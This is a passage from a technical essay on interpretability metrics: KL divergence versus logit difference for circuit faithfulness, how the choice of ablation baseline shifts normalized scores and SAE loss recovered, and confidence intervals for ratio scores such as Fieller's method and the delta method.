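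McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with the model's loss, the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. The same ablation recovers 82% of the head's net effect on loss, but only 45% if they average the absolute changes, which keeps increases and decreases from canceling. They attribute the low figure to the many tokens on which the head is not very useful. Another part of the reason is probably that KL divergence grows with the square of small logit errors, while loss changes in proportion to them. A KL ratio of 0.231 corresponds to errors about 48% as large as those from full ablation (the square root of 0.231), which gives a score of about 52%.

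Squaring also causes numerical trouble. When a patch to a single edge shifts a logit by 0.001, the KL is at most about 0.0000001, which is close to the rounding error of standard 32-bit arithmetic. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recomputed edge scores from a widely used circuit library at higher precision, and counted an original score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. The scores were wrong for 19% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small, 46% for Greater-Than, and 59% for IOI in GPT-2 medium.

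These errors affect scores below about 0.000001, so they change which minor edges pass a low threshold but not which 1,000 edges score highest. With 16-bit numbers, however, only 38% of the top 1,000 edges in GPT-2 medium were correct. Yang and colleagues removed nearly all of the errors by computing KL from the logits instead of from rounded probabilities.

### When the model is almost certain

The factor p(1 − p) in the approximation makes KL depend on the model's confidence. In the running example, a shortfall of 1.0 in the logit difference produces a divergence of 0.031 nats. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9999, the same shortfall would produce 0.00007 nats. But if the circuit gave the wrong answer that same probability, the divergence would be 9.2 nats. An average over prompts can therefore depend almost entirely on the few where the answer flips.

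Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, had a similar problem when studying models that write out their reasoning before answering. They called the reasoning faithful if the answer really depends on it. To measure how much the answer depends directly on the prompt, they stopped the answer tokens from attending to the prompt and computed the KL from the model's normal answer distribution. After they trained a model to repair buggy code, its answers became nearly deterministic. The KL effect then varied strongly with the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out their probabilities are, rising over some ranges of entropy and falling over others. A gradient-based measure varied much more smoothly.

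Jia and colleagues suspect that large KL values partly reflect the instability of comparing two sharply peaked distributions. KL also misled them when they compared two models given misleading hints, this time by blocking the answer's access to the reasoning. Other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged a hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, yet the KL test suggested that Qwen3-8B relied less on its reasoning. Jia and colleagues still recommend KL as a supplementary measure, especially when researchers can see a model's outputs but not its weights.

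The experiments in this work did not include circuits, so they do not show that published KL scores for circuits are wrong. But the calculation is the same, so anyone studying circuits in a very confident model should check whether a few prompts account for most of the divergence.

### Using KL to choose edges

Hanna and colleagues used KL to select edges, but still evaluated the finished circuits with each task's own metric. Patching edges one at a time is slow, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates every effect from the gradient on the clean prompt. Plain EAP cannot use KL, because the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero. This is the minimum, so the gradient is also zero and every edge would get a score of zero. Their variant, EAP-IG, avoids this by averaging gradients over five inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt.

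On IOI, EAP-IG circuits selected by logit difference leveled off at a normalized faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8. Circuits selected by KL did not have this shortfall. On Hypernymy, the task of naming a category, KL selection produced a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, while plain EAP reached only half that faithfulness.

Hanna and colleagues were wary of the Hypernymy result because circuits based on actual patching did not do as well. They suggest that the KL-selected circuit may be missing important heads that work against the correct answer. Leaving out such heads raises the probability difference, which can offset the effect of leaving out helpful heads. The circuit would then match the model's value and score 100% only because the two errors cancel. Measuring the finished circuit's KL would be a useful check, but it would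 not reveal the problem if the errors also canceled across the rest of the vocabulary.

### What KL and logit difference each miss

Three invented circuits show how far the two measures can differ. As before, the full model's logit difference is 3.0 and the corrupted run's is −1.0.

| Circuit | Gap-normalized logit difference | KL recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoots, with a logit difference of 4.0 | 125% | 98% |
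| Keeps the logit difference at 3.0, but gives 70% of the probability to other words | 100% | −12% |
| Loses all preference between the names, which have only 1% of the model's probability, but predicts all other words well | 25% | 96% |

The overshooting circuit gets nearly the same KL score as one that falls short, so a researcher cannot tell from KL alone whether a circuit is too weak or too strong. In the Docstring experiments, for example, one ACDC circuit had a logit difference of 0.58 against the model's 0.48, which is 121% on the plain ratio, and a KL of 0.33 nats. The KL shows that the circuit differs from the model, but the logit difference is needed to see that the circuit favors the right answer more strongly.

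The second circuit would produce the wrong text most of the time, and a logit difference cannot show this. Its KL score is negative because the full model in this example assigns no probability to other words, so the circuit is further from the full model than the corrupted run is.

In the third case, the corrupted prompt changes the predictions for other words by an extra 0.5 nats. The circuit gets those words right and scores 96%, although it has lost the behavior the researchers wanted to explain. McDougall and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that KL changes little when an ablation affects an unlikely token. If an ablation lowers the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 by 3.0, the KL is only 0.0002 nats, but the loss rises by 3.0 if that token comes next.

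A low KL alone is therefore weak evidence about answers that the model gives little probability, as is a matching logit difference about the text a circuit would produce. Reporting both would expose all three invented circuits, but it would not expose every bad circuit. Geng and colleagues found that either measure can give a better score to the worse of two circuits.

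## Choosing what counts as zero

In the running example, 0% corresponds to the corrupted run's logit difference of −1.0. A different corrupted prompt or kind of ablation would change this zero point, and the circuit's percentage would change even if its output stayed the same.

### Converting one score into the other

Let f be the plain ratio, m(C) / m(M). Let r be −m(∅) / m(M), which measures how strongly the corrupted run favors the wrong answer, as a share of the full model's preference for the right one. Dividing the top and bottom of the gap-normalized score by m(M) gives

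score = (f + r) / (1 + r)

In the running example, f is 2/3 and r is 1/3, so the score is 1 divided by 4/3, or 75%. The table shows how the same plain ratio converts under other lower references:

| Plain ratio f | r = −0.5 (corrupted run keeps half the preference) | r = 0 (no preference) | r = 1/3 (running example) | r = 1 (mirror image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 74% | 87% | 90% | 93.5% |
| 67% | 33% | 67% | 75% | 83% |
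| 0% | −100% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

In the last column, as with the TransformerLens prompts, the corrupted run favors the wrong answer exactly as strongly as the full model favors the right one, so a circuit with no preference between the two names scores 50%.

The formula can also be written in terms of what the circuit lacks:

1 − score = (1 − f) / (1 + r)

Using a mirror-image prompt as the zero point halves every measured shortfall from the full model's logit difference. For example, a circuit with 70% of the full model's logit difference gets a gap-normalized score of 85%.

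Mirror images are common because they make good experiments. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, patching from a counterfactual prompt is meant to push the model toward the opposite answer. The benchmark measures the output as the logit of the original prompt's correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's correct answer. If the model handles both prompts equally well, r is close to 1. Wang and colleagues computed their means from sentences with three unrelated names, which should give an r near zero because they favor neither of the original names. Their 87% would therefore stay at about 87% after normalization.

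The conversion assumes that the circuit's own output stays fixed. In most circuit experiments it does not, because activations from the corrupted prompt also replace the activations outside the circuit. Changing that prompt or the ablation method therefore changes f as well as r, and researchers have to run the circuit again to measure the new f.

### What each ablation leaves in place

Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Mean ablation and resampling remove only what varies across the prompts they draw on. Miller and colleagues point out that removing only this variation lets researchers isolate a narrow task while leaving general abilities, such as grammar, intact.

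Mean ablation and resampling can still set 0% on the normalized scale at different accuracies. Miller and colleagues tested whether Pythia-2.8B, a language model, could name a famous athlete's sport from football, baseball and basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as random guessing. Resampling gave 0%, because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and carried information about that sport. If the intact model were always right, a circuit that guessed at random would have a normalized score of about 0% against the mean-ablated reference and 33% against the resampled one.

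Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all of these ablations on one scale. They study models that judge whether a statement is true or false, and pair each statement with a version that has the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint c = (a + a′) / 2. Setting the neuron to any value v then amounts to a dose of

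λ = (v − c) / (a − c)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Zero ablation has a dose of 0 only if the midpoint between the true and false values is zero. If a hypothetical neuron has a value of 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones, setting it to zero on a true statement is a dose of −3, well past the value for a false statement. On a false statement, the dose is +3, so the ablation triples the signal it was meant to remove. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over a balanced set of statements, which is 3, gives a dose of 0 in both cases, but an unbalanced set would move the mean away from the midpoint. With resampling, the dose depends on the other prompt's activation.

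The dose also affects how the rest of the network responds. In four models, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons that together carry just over half of the effect on the true-or-false answer. They then measured 81 later units at several doses. Between −1 and +1, the contributions of 68 units changed almost linearly with the dose, and 52 of these opposed the signal from the main neurons. Beyond −1, the response levels off. Two ablations that both supposedly remove the same neuron can therefore trigger different amounts of apparent compensation, which changes the measured effect.

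Zero ablation can still be useful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with mean ablation to see whether the findings hold. The paper acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.

### When the ablation decides which circuit is correct

Researchers could choose an ablation more easily if they could check its results against a known circuit. Miller and colleagues tried this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance. One of their programs, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

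In the compiled model, the attention head in the second layer has a connection from the input, which it uses only to get the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so resampling replaces them with identical values and the connection counts as unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions and breaks the program, so by that method the connection belongs in the circuit.

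Conmy and colleagues had included the connection in their ground truth, but the three search methods they tested (ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP) used or approximated resampling, so the methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues limited the ground truth to the connections needed under resampling, and adapted Subnetwork Probing and HISP to work on edges, as ACDC already did. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

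Both versions of the circuit are correct, but for different tasks, since only one task includes working out where each character is and the other takes the positions as given. For IOI, Miller and colleagues similarly recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for those who want only the mechanism that selects the right name. The lower reference therefore sets the scale and also determines how much of the model's behavior the gap contains.

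Even for a fixed task, the choice of ablation can affect which components look important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches the IOI circuit for backup heads, which take over when other heads stop working. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them one at a time gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with mean ablation. The paper's own method measures what a head does once others are already ablated, and it scores at least 0.94 with all three, so some searches are much less sensitive to the choice of ablation than others.

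### The same IOI circuit under different ablations

Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% by mean-ablating whole heads outside the circuit, and they treated each head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and the formula but varied the rest of the procedure:

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
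| Use resampling instead of the mean | Lower (clear for heads, not statistically significant for edges) |
| Ablate outside components at every position, without the circuit's position limits | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more sentences | Higher |

Ablating a head changes its output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes only what one component receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so ablating edges at those positions is the closest test of their hypothesis. The median score in that test was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that such a result would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

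The effects of resampling and of the number of sentences probably have the same cause. An average over a few sentences still carries traces of the names in them, and these traces fade as more sentences are added. Resampling is the extreme case, with only one sentence, so it feeds a specific wrong name into the rest of the model.

Resampling can also be the easier test. In early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying, so the paper uses mean ablation. The choice of prompts may explain the difference. If the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one by a single word, patching leaves all other information intact outside the circuit, so a very incomplete circuit can still do well. Resampling from prompts with unrelated names,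 as in the IOI test, removes much more.

### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or conflict with information from other components. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance.

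To minimize spoofing, they replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over inputs x

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a measure of the difference between the two outputs, such as KL divergence. Gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, finds the constant a. Because a is the same for every input, it carries no information about any particular input.

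Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from an unrelated prompt all do at least as much damage on average as ablating with a*, the constant that does the least average damage. Zero and the mean are themselves constants, so neither can do less damage than a*. Resampling averages the damage over many constants, and that average cannot be lower than the damage from a*.

Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 88.9% as much as patching in the component's activation on a matched prompt with different names.

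These figures give a rough idea of how much the lower reference can change a score. Suppose that researchers replace a component with an imperfect copy, and the copy does a tenth as much damage as zero ablation. If the medians all applied to this one component, the copy would score as follows:

| Ablation that defines 0% | Size of the gap (zero ablation = 1) | Score of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 90% |
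| Resampling, unrelated prompt | 0.63 | 84% |
| Mean | 0.34 | 70% |
| Patching, matched prompt | 0.12 | 20% |
| Optimal | 0.11 | 10% |

The copy is equally good in every row. It scores 90% against zero ablation because zero ablation does nine times as much damage as withholding the component's information.

Circuits are less straightforward because the ablation also affects the circuit's own output. In 1,000-edge IOI circuits found by Li and Janson's search method, optimal ablation gave a KL divergence 32% lower than matched prompts, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. A better ablation shrinks both the circuit's error and the gap that error is divided by, so the normalized score can rise or fall.

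Li and Janson also compared the hand-found circuits with the best ones of the same size. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits' KL divergence was 29% lower on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found ones had divergences 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. They conclude that spoofing makes the hand-found circuits look much worse than they are. This is plausible, but it assumes that the hand-found circuits are nearly right, and they are known to be imperfect.

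Optimal ablation also has practical drawbacks. The best constants depend on which components are in the circuit, so researchers have to train them again for every circuit. This rules out searches such as ACDC, which would need new constants for every edge they consider. A circuit and the empty circuit also get different constants, whereas zero or mean ablation uses the same replacement values for both.

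### Loss recovered

Researchers have debated the lower reference most in work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained on the activations from one place in a language model. It approximates each activation as a constant vector plus a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, selected from a learned dictionary of thousands or even millions. Researchers hope each feature stands for something a person can understand.

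To check how much the approximation loses, they insert it into the model in place of the original activation and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. The usual score, loss recovered, is

1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zero ablation − original loss)

This is the gap formula with negative loss as the output measure. Suppose the original loss is 2, the reconstruction raises it to 3, and zero ablation, which defines 0%, raises it to 13. The score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. If mean ablation defines 0% instead and raises the loss to only 5, the score is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. Unlike in a circuit experiment, changing the reference does not affect the reconstruction, so the difference between the two scores comes entirely from the denominator.

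An increase in loss from 2 to 3 is large, because it means the model typically gives the actual next token only 37% (1/e) as much probability as before. A much smaller language model with a loss of 3 would also "recover" 91% of the larger model's loss by this measure.

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used loss recovered to compare a new kind of SAE with the standard one, but conceded in an appendix that zero ablation is arguably too poor a baseline. They report that zeroing the residual stream at layer 13 of Gemma-7B raises the loss from 2.54 to 30.36. A model that gave all of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of only about 12.5. A reconstruction that reduced Gemma to this uniform guessing would therefore still score 64% on loss recovered.

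They also point out that an SAE's score under zero ablation does not fall to 0% as it uses fewer features. With no active features, an SAE outputs only its constant vector, which is typically close to the mean activation. In the example above, an SAE that outputs exactly the mean has a loss of 5, so it scores 73% against zero ablation and 0% against mean ablation, even though it has identified no features.

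The size of the gap also varies enormously within one model. The next table uses the published losses for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, and assumes in each case that the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.02:

| Where the SAE is inserted | Loss with zero ablation | Gap | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 17.05 | 99.9% |
| MLP output | 2.69 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Attention output | 2.57 | 0.03 | 33% |

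All three SAEs harm the model's predictions equally. Zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions because the stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, while the model still predicts fairly well when only one attention or MLP output is zeroed. For this reason, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that the raw increase in loss may be more informative for comparing SAEs at different places in the same model.

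### Whether the choice affects comparisons

Rajamanoharan and colleagues nevertheless argue that their conclusions do not depend on the baseline. At any one place in a model, the original and ablated losses are the same for every SAE. Switching to mean ablation or raw loss therefore changes the numbers on the vertical axis of their graphs but not how the SAEs rank.

The argument is sound for rankings, because dividing every SAE's increase in loss by the same positive gap preserves their order. Suppose a second SAE in the example has a loss of 2.5. It scores 95% to the first SAE's 91% against zero ablation, and 83% to 67% against mean ablation. Under either baseline, its increase in loss is half that of the first. But a reader who sees 95% and 91% may well conclude that both SAEs are nearly perfect and hardly differ, which the argument does not justify. In later work, the same group compared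 Gated SAEs with other types by the raw increase in loss.

Mean ablation is also flawed because it can lower the loss. This happened at the attention output in layer 27 of Gemma-7B, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the text they used and Gemma's training data. The gap would then be negative, and the formula would give higher scores to SAEs that increase the loss.

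*How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, a forum post, keeps the mean as the baseline but reports the harm instead of the recovery. Its "performance hit" is the increase in loss from using the SAE divided by the increase from mean ablation, which is 33% for the first SAE in the example. The post recommends fitting a curve to the performance hit as a function of the number of active features. The curve should level off near 1 as that number approaches zero, which gives the scale a natural endpoint.

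### Measuring the loss in training compute

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the comparison with an ablated model with an estimate of the computation needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model containing the SAE. For an SAE with 16 million features inserted into GPT-4, this was 10% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered with zero ablation.

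These two figures are compatible because a model's loss falls slowly as its training compute grows. Suppose a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.2 instead of 2.0. If zero ablation gives a loss of 13, as before, an SAE that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 scores 98.2%, even though the resulting loss is the same as that of the model trained with 90% less compute.

Compute is a more meaningful scale than distance from a broken model, since people know roughly what a smaller or less trained model can do. But it is harder to measure, because researchers have to fit a curve to the losses of other models trained in a similar way with less compute. Companies with a whole family of models have this data, unlike someone who has only an SAE and the model it was trained on. Equal average loss also does not guarantee equal abilities, because an SAE may badly damage a few abilities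 while a smaller model is slightly worse at everything.

### What recent work uses

Zero ablation remains common in SAE research despite the criticism. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs of seven types. The paper treats the trade-off between reconstruction quality and the number of active features as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, and adds measures of whether the features are understandable and cleanly separated. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses zero ablation, on 1,000 stretches of text. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have argued for and used mean ablation, so published values of loss recovered are not all comparable.

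Zero-ablation scores are often so high that they barely distinguish one SAE from another. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one set of SAEs scores between 0.979 and 0.997 on loss recovered, but between 0.65 and 0.84 on how well a language model can describe their features. An SAE with a hundredth of the largest training budget still reaches 0.995 on loss recovered. If the gap between the original and zero-ablated loss is the same for all of these SAEs, the one with the lowest loss recovered increases the loss about seven times as much as the one with the highest.

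Circuit research has largely moved away from zero ablation. Mueller and colleagues use counterfactual prompts as their standard and include mean and optimal ablation for comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the gap formula with a fully mean-ablated model as the lower reference. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* asks researchers to state the ablation rule alongside every score. Readers need to know the rule before they compare scores.

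A mean baseline does not guarantee a demanding test. Variance explained, another common SAE score, compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the error from always outputting the mean activation, so 0% already corresponds to the mean. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lies along a single direction. A few extremely large activation values, in only a few dimensions and at a few token positions, cause this concentration.

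SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If it accounts for a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is approximately the reported unexplained share divided by 1 − w. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where w is about 0.999, SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, so the usual score understates the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890. Delisle and Tan correct for this by removing the dominant direction from both the error and the variance used to normalize it.

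## Dividing by a small or uncertain number

Researchers estimate the numerator and the gap of a normalized score from a sample of prompts or text, and another sample would give slightly different values. These differences affect the score most when the gap is small. The SAE at Gemma-7B's attention output, for example, scored 33% with a gap of 0.03, but it would score 50% if the gap were 0.04 and 0% if the gap were 0.02.

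In an invented small-gap experiment, the circuit's logit difference is 0.30 above the corrupted run's, and the gap is 0.40. In an invented large-gap experiment, these numbers are 2.25 and 3.00. Both circuits score 75%. We assume that the errors in these four numbers are independent and that each number has a standard error of 0.15, meaning that it typically varies by about that much from one sample of prompts to the next.

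Fieller's method, the classic way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio, gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 88% for the large-gap experiment. For the small-gap experiment, the interval runs from about 1% to 325%, so the circuit could do almost nothing or produce more than three times the full model's effect.

### Why the ratio has no mean

An average over many prompts is approximately normally distributed, so it has some chance of falling near zero. In the small-gap experiment, about 2% of samples would produce a measured gap below 0.10, and a numerator of 0.30 would then give a score above 300%. The measured gap would be negative in about one in 260 samples.

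Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, points out that the ratio of two normal variables has no mean or variance in theory, however far the denominator usually is from zero. This is because the denominator can still fall close to zero. Denominators between 0.001 and 0.01 are about a tenth as common as those between 0.01 and 0.1, but they make the ratio about ten times as large, so the two ranges contribute about equally to its average size. Each further tenfold step toward zero adds about the same amount again, so the total grows without limit.

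The worst case occurs when the numerator and denominator are independent and both have a true value of zero. The ratio then follows a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with much heavier tails. Franz (2007) explains in *Ratios* that averaging many such ratios does not help, because their mean varies exactly as much as a single ratio.

In practice, the missing mean matters only if the denominator has a realistic chance of coming close to zero. Marsaglia showed in 1965 that any ratio of two jointly normal variables, even correlated ones, can be shifted and rescaled into a ratio of two independent normal variables. The original ratio has five parameters and the simpler form has four, but one of the five is redundant because multiplying the numerator and denominator by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. David Hinkley objected to the difference in parameter counts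 in 1969, but later published a correction.

For the simpler form, Marsaglia found that the ratio is close to normal if the denominator's mean is more than 4 standard deviations from zero and the numerator's mean is less than about 2.26 standard deviations from zero. In one of his examples, the numerator has a mean of 30.5 and a standard deviation of 5, the denominator has a mean of 32 and a standard deviation of 4, and their correlation is 0.8. After conversion to the simpler form, the denominator's mean is 8 standard deviations from zero. The ratio is almost exactly normal, with a mean of 0.952 and a standard deviation of 0.096.

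### The delta method

The usual shortcut for the standard error of a ratio is the delta method, which replaces the curve of the ratio with a straight line near the measured values. Let N be the numerator, D the denominator, s_N and s_D their standard errors, and s_ND the covariance of their errors. The standard error of N / D is then approximately

|N / D| × √(s_N² / N² + s_D² / D² − 2 s_ND / (N D))

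For Marsaglia's example, this gives 0.094, close to his 0.096. For the large-gap experiment, the standard error is 6.25 percentage points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) is 63% to 87%, almost the same as Fieller's.

For the small-gap experiment, the delta method gives an interval of −17% to 167%. The upper limit is far too low because the method treats the score as a linear function of the gap, when the score actually rises more and more steeply as the gap shrinks. With a numerator of 0.30, the score would be 43% if the gap were two standard errors higher, at 0.70, and 300% if it were two standard errors lower, at 0.10. The lower limit is also odd, because the interval includes 0% even though the numerator is exactly 2 standard errors above zero, which is just enough to conclude that the circuit has an effect.

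The curve also biases the ratio, because an underestimate of the gap raises the score more than an equal overestimate lowers it. Adding the next term of the approximation gives a bias of about

(N / D) × (s_D² / D² − s_ND / (N D))

This is 0.2 percentage points in the large-gap experiment and 10.5 in the small-gap one. Statisticians have proposed several corrections, but Franz reports that they do not seem to perform much better in practice than the plain ratio.

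### Fieller's interval

The statistician Edgar Fieller developed his method in papers published between 1932 and 1954. It avoids division by asking which ratios are compatible with the data. If the true ratio is ρ, the true value of N − ρD is zero. Its standard error is

√(s_N² − 2ρ s_ND + ρ² s_D²)

The interval contains every ρ for which N − ρD is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. (With only a few prompts, a slightly larger number from Student's t-distribution replaces 1.96.)

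If the true ratio were 300%, N − 3D would differ from zero only by sampling error. In the small-gap experiment, N − 3D is 0.30 − 1.20 = −0.90, with a standard error of 0.47. This is 1.9 standard errors from zero, so the data do not rule out 300%. In the large-gap experiment, N − 3D is −6.75 with the same standard error. This is about 14 standard errors from zero, which rules out 300%.

Solving for the ratios that just pass the test gives the limits of the interval, where t is 1.96:

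(N D − t² s_ND ± √((N D − t² s_ND)² − (D² − t² s_D²)(N² − t² s_N²))) / (D² − t² s_D²)

The same test explains why the interval can be infinitely long. When ρ is very large, N hardly matters, so N − ρD is about −ρD and its standard error is about ρ s_D. This puts N − ρD about D / s_D standard errors from zero, however large ρ becomes. If D is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, every sufficiently large ratio passes the test, whether positive or negative.

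von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show this with a drawing. They plot the measured denominator on the horizontal axis and the numerator on the vertical axis, and draw an ellipse around that point to represent the uncertainty. The slope of a line from the origin to any point is a ratio, so the lines from the origin that pass through the ellipse give the confidence set. If the ellipse touches the vertical axis, where the denominator is zero, some of these lines are vertical or nearly so, and the set has no upper or lower limit. If the ellipse contains the origin itself, every line passes through it and the data exclude no ratio at all.

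The table shows these cases for a score that is always 75%, with independent standard errors of 0.15:

| Gap | Gap in standard errors | Fieller's 95% set | Delta method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 20 | 63% to 88% | 63% to 87% |
| 1.20 | 8 | 48% to 112% | 44% to 106% |
| 0.45 | 3 | 9% to 252% | −7% to 157% |
| 0.40 | 2.7 | 1% to 325% | −17% to 167% |
| 0.24 | 1.6 | everything except −211% to −89% | −78% to 228% |
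| 0.20 | 1.3 | everything | −109% to 259% |

Fieller's method has to allow results like those in the last two rows, because statisticians have proved that any method whose intervals are always finite can miss its intended confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Von Luxburg and Franz suggest that such results are the main reason researchers avoid Fieller's method. If the numerator is 0.30, a true gap of 0.001 gives a true ratio of 30,000%, and a true gap of −0.001 gives −30,000%. No realistic sample can distinguish these two gaps, and no interval of moderate length contains both ratios.

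*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) proves that, without assuming normality, confidence intervals of finite length can have guaranteed coverage for a given sample size. If the denominator may be close to zero, this is possible only up to a certain confidence level.

### How the alternatives perform

Franz compared the methods in simulations with known true ratios. In all of them, Fieller's intervals contained the true ratio close to 95% of the time. The delta method did about as well when the denominator was clearly different from zero, but failed otherwise. In one real dataset he reanalyzed, the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's upper limit for the ratio was 498, while every other method he applied gave a limit below 10.

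Interpretability researchers often use the bootstrap instead. They repeatedly draw a new sample of prompts from the original one, with replacement, and recompute the score each time. In the simplest version, the interval is the middle 95% of the recomputed scores. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) reports bootstrap intervals for patches in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, which had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence of zeros and ones. Patching the full activation vector at layer 24 restored 0.887 of the logit difference, with an interval of 0.838 to 0.939.

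The ordinary bootstrap always produces finite intervals, so it has the same weakness as the delta method. Franz found that it too worked well when the denominator was clearly nonzero and failed otherwise. He recommends a variant by J. T. Gene Hwang, which uses the bootstrap to estimate the distribution of N − ρD divided by its standard error, then solves for ρ as Fieller did. This variant can return an infinite set when the denominator is not clearly different from zero, and it handles skewed data better than Fieller's method.

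A simpler shortcut is to treat the gap as an exact number and put error bars only on the numerator. Franz calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it. In the small-gap experiment, it gives an interval of 2% to 148%, less than half as long as Fieller's. Anyone who calculates the gap once and then divides both the patched results and their error bars by it is using this method.

### Errors that the numerator and the gap share

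The examples so far have assumed that the errors in the numerator and the gap are independent, which is unrealistic for patching. The numerator is m(C) − m(∅) and the gap is m(M) − m(∅), so an error in the lower reference m(∅) changes both by the same amount. If the three averages had independent errors of equal size, the shared reference alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the numerator and the gap. The three averages also come from the same prompts, and a prompt with an unusually large gap often has an unusually large numerator too, which raises the correlation further.

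The correlation changes the intervals considerably:

| Correlation of the errors | Small-gap experiment | Large-gap experiment |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1% to 443% | 61% to 91% |
| 0 | 1% to 325% | 63% to 88% |
| 0.5 | 2% to 206% | 66% to 84% |
| 0.9 | 4% to 110% | 70% to 79% |

A positive correlation makes the ratio more precise because errors that raise the numerator and the gap by the same proportion cancel. Researchers who ignore the correlation can therefore overstate the uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.9, the zero-variance method would give the large-gap circuit an interval of 65% to 85%, about twice as wide as necessary.

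However, correlation does not remove the need for a clear gap. Whether Fieller's interval is finite depends only on D and s_D, so covariance cannot make it finite if the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The delta method also remains unreliable in the small-gap experiment. At a correlation of 0.9, its interval of 41% to 109% seems to rule out a circuit that recovers only 20% of the gap, but Fieller's interval of 4% to 110% includes 20%.

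Researchers can estimate the covariance without running the model again. They need the numerator and the gap for each prompt, n_i and d_i. For k prompts,

s_ND = Σ (n_i − N)(d_i − D) / (k (k − 1))

Published averages and standard errors are not enough to calculate it, so a reader usually cannot reconstruct the interval for someone else's score.

### Mediation analysis

Psychologists and epidemiologists had this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Mediation analysis asks how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. An exercise program might lower blood pressure partly by reducing weight, for example. In the simplest linear model, a is the effect of the cause on the mediator, b is the effect of the mediator on the outcome, and c′ is the direct effect that bypasses the mediator. The indirect effect is ab, the total effect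 is ab + c′, and

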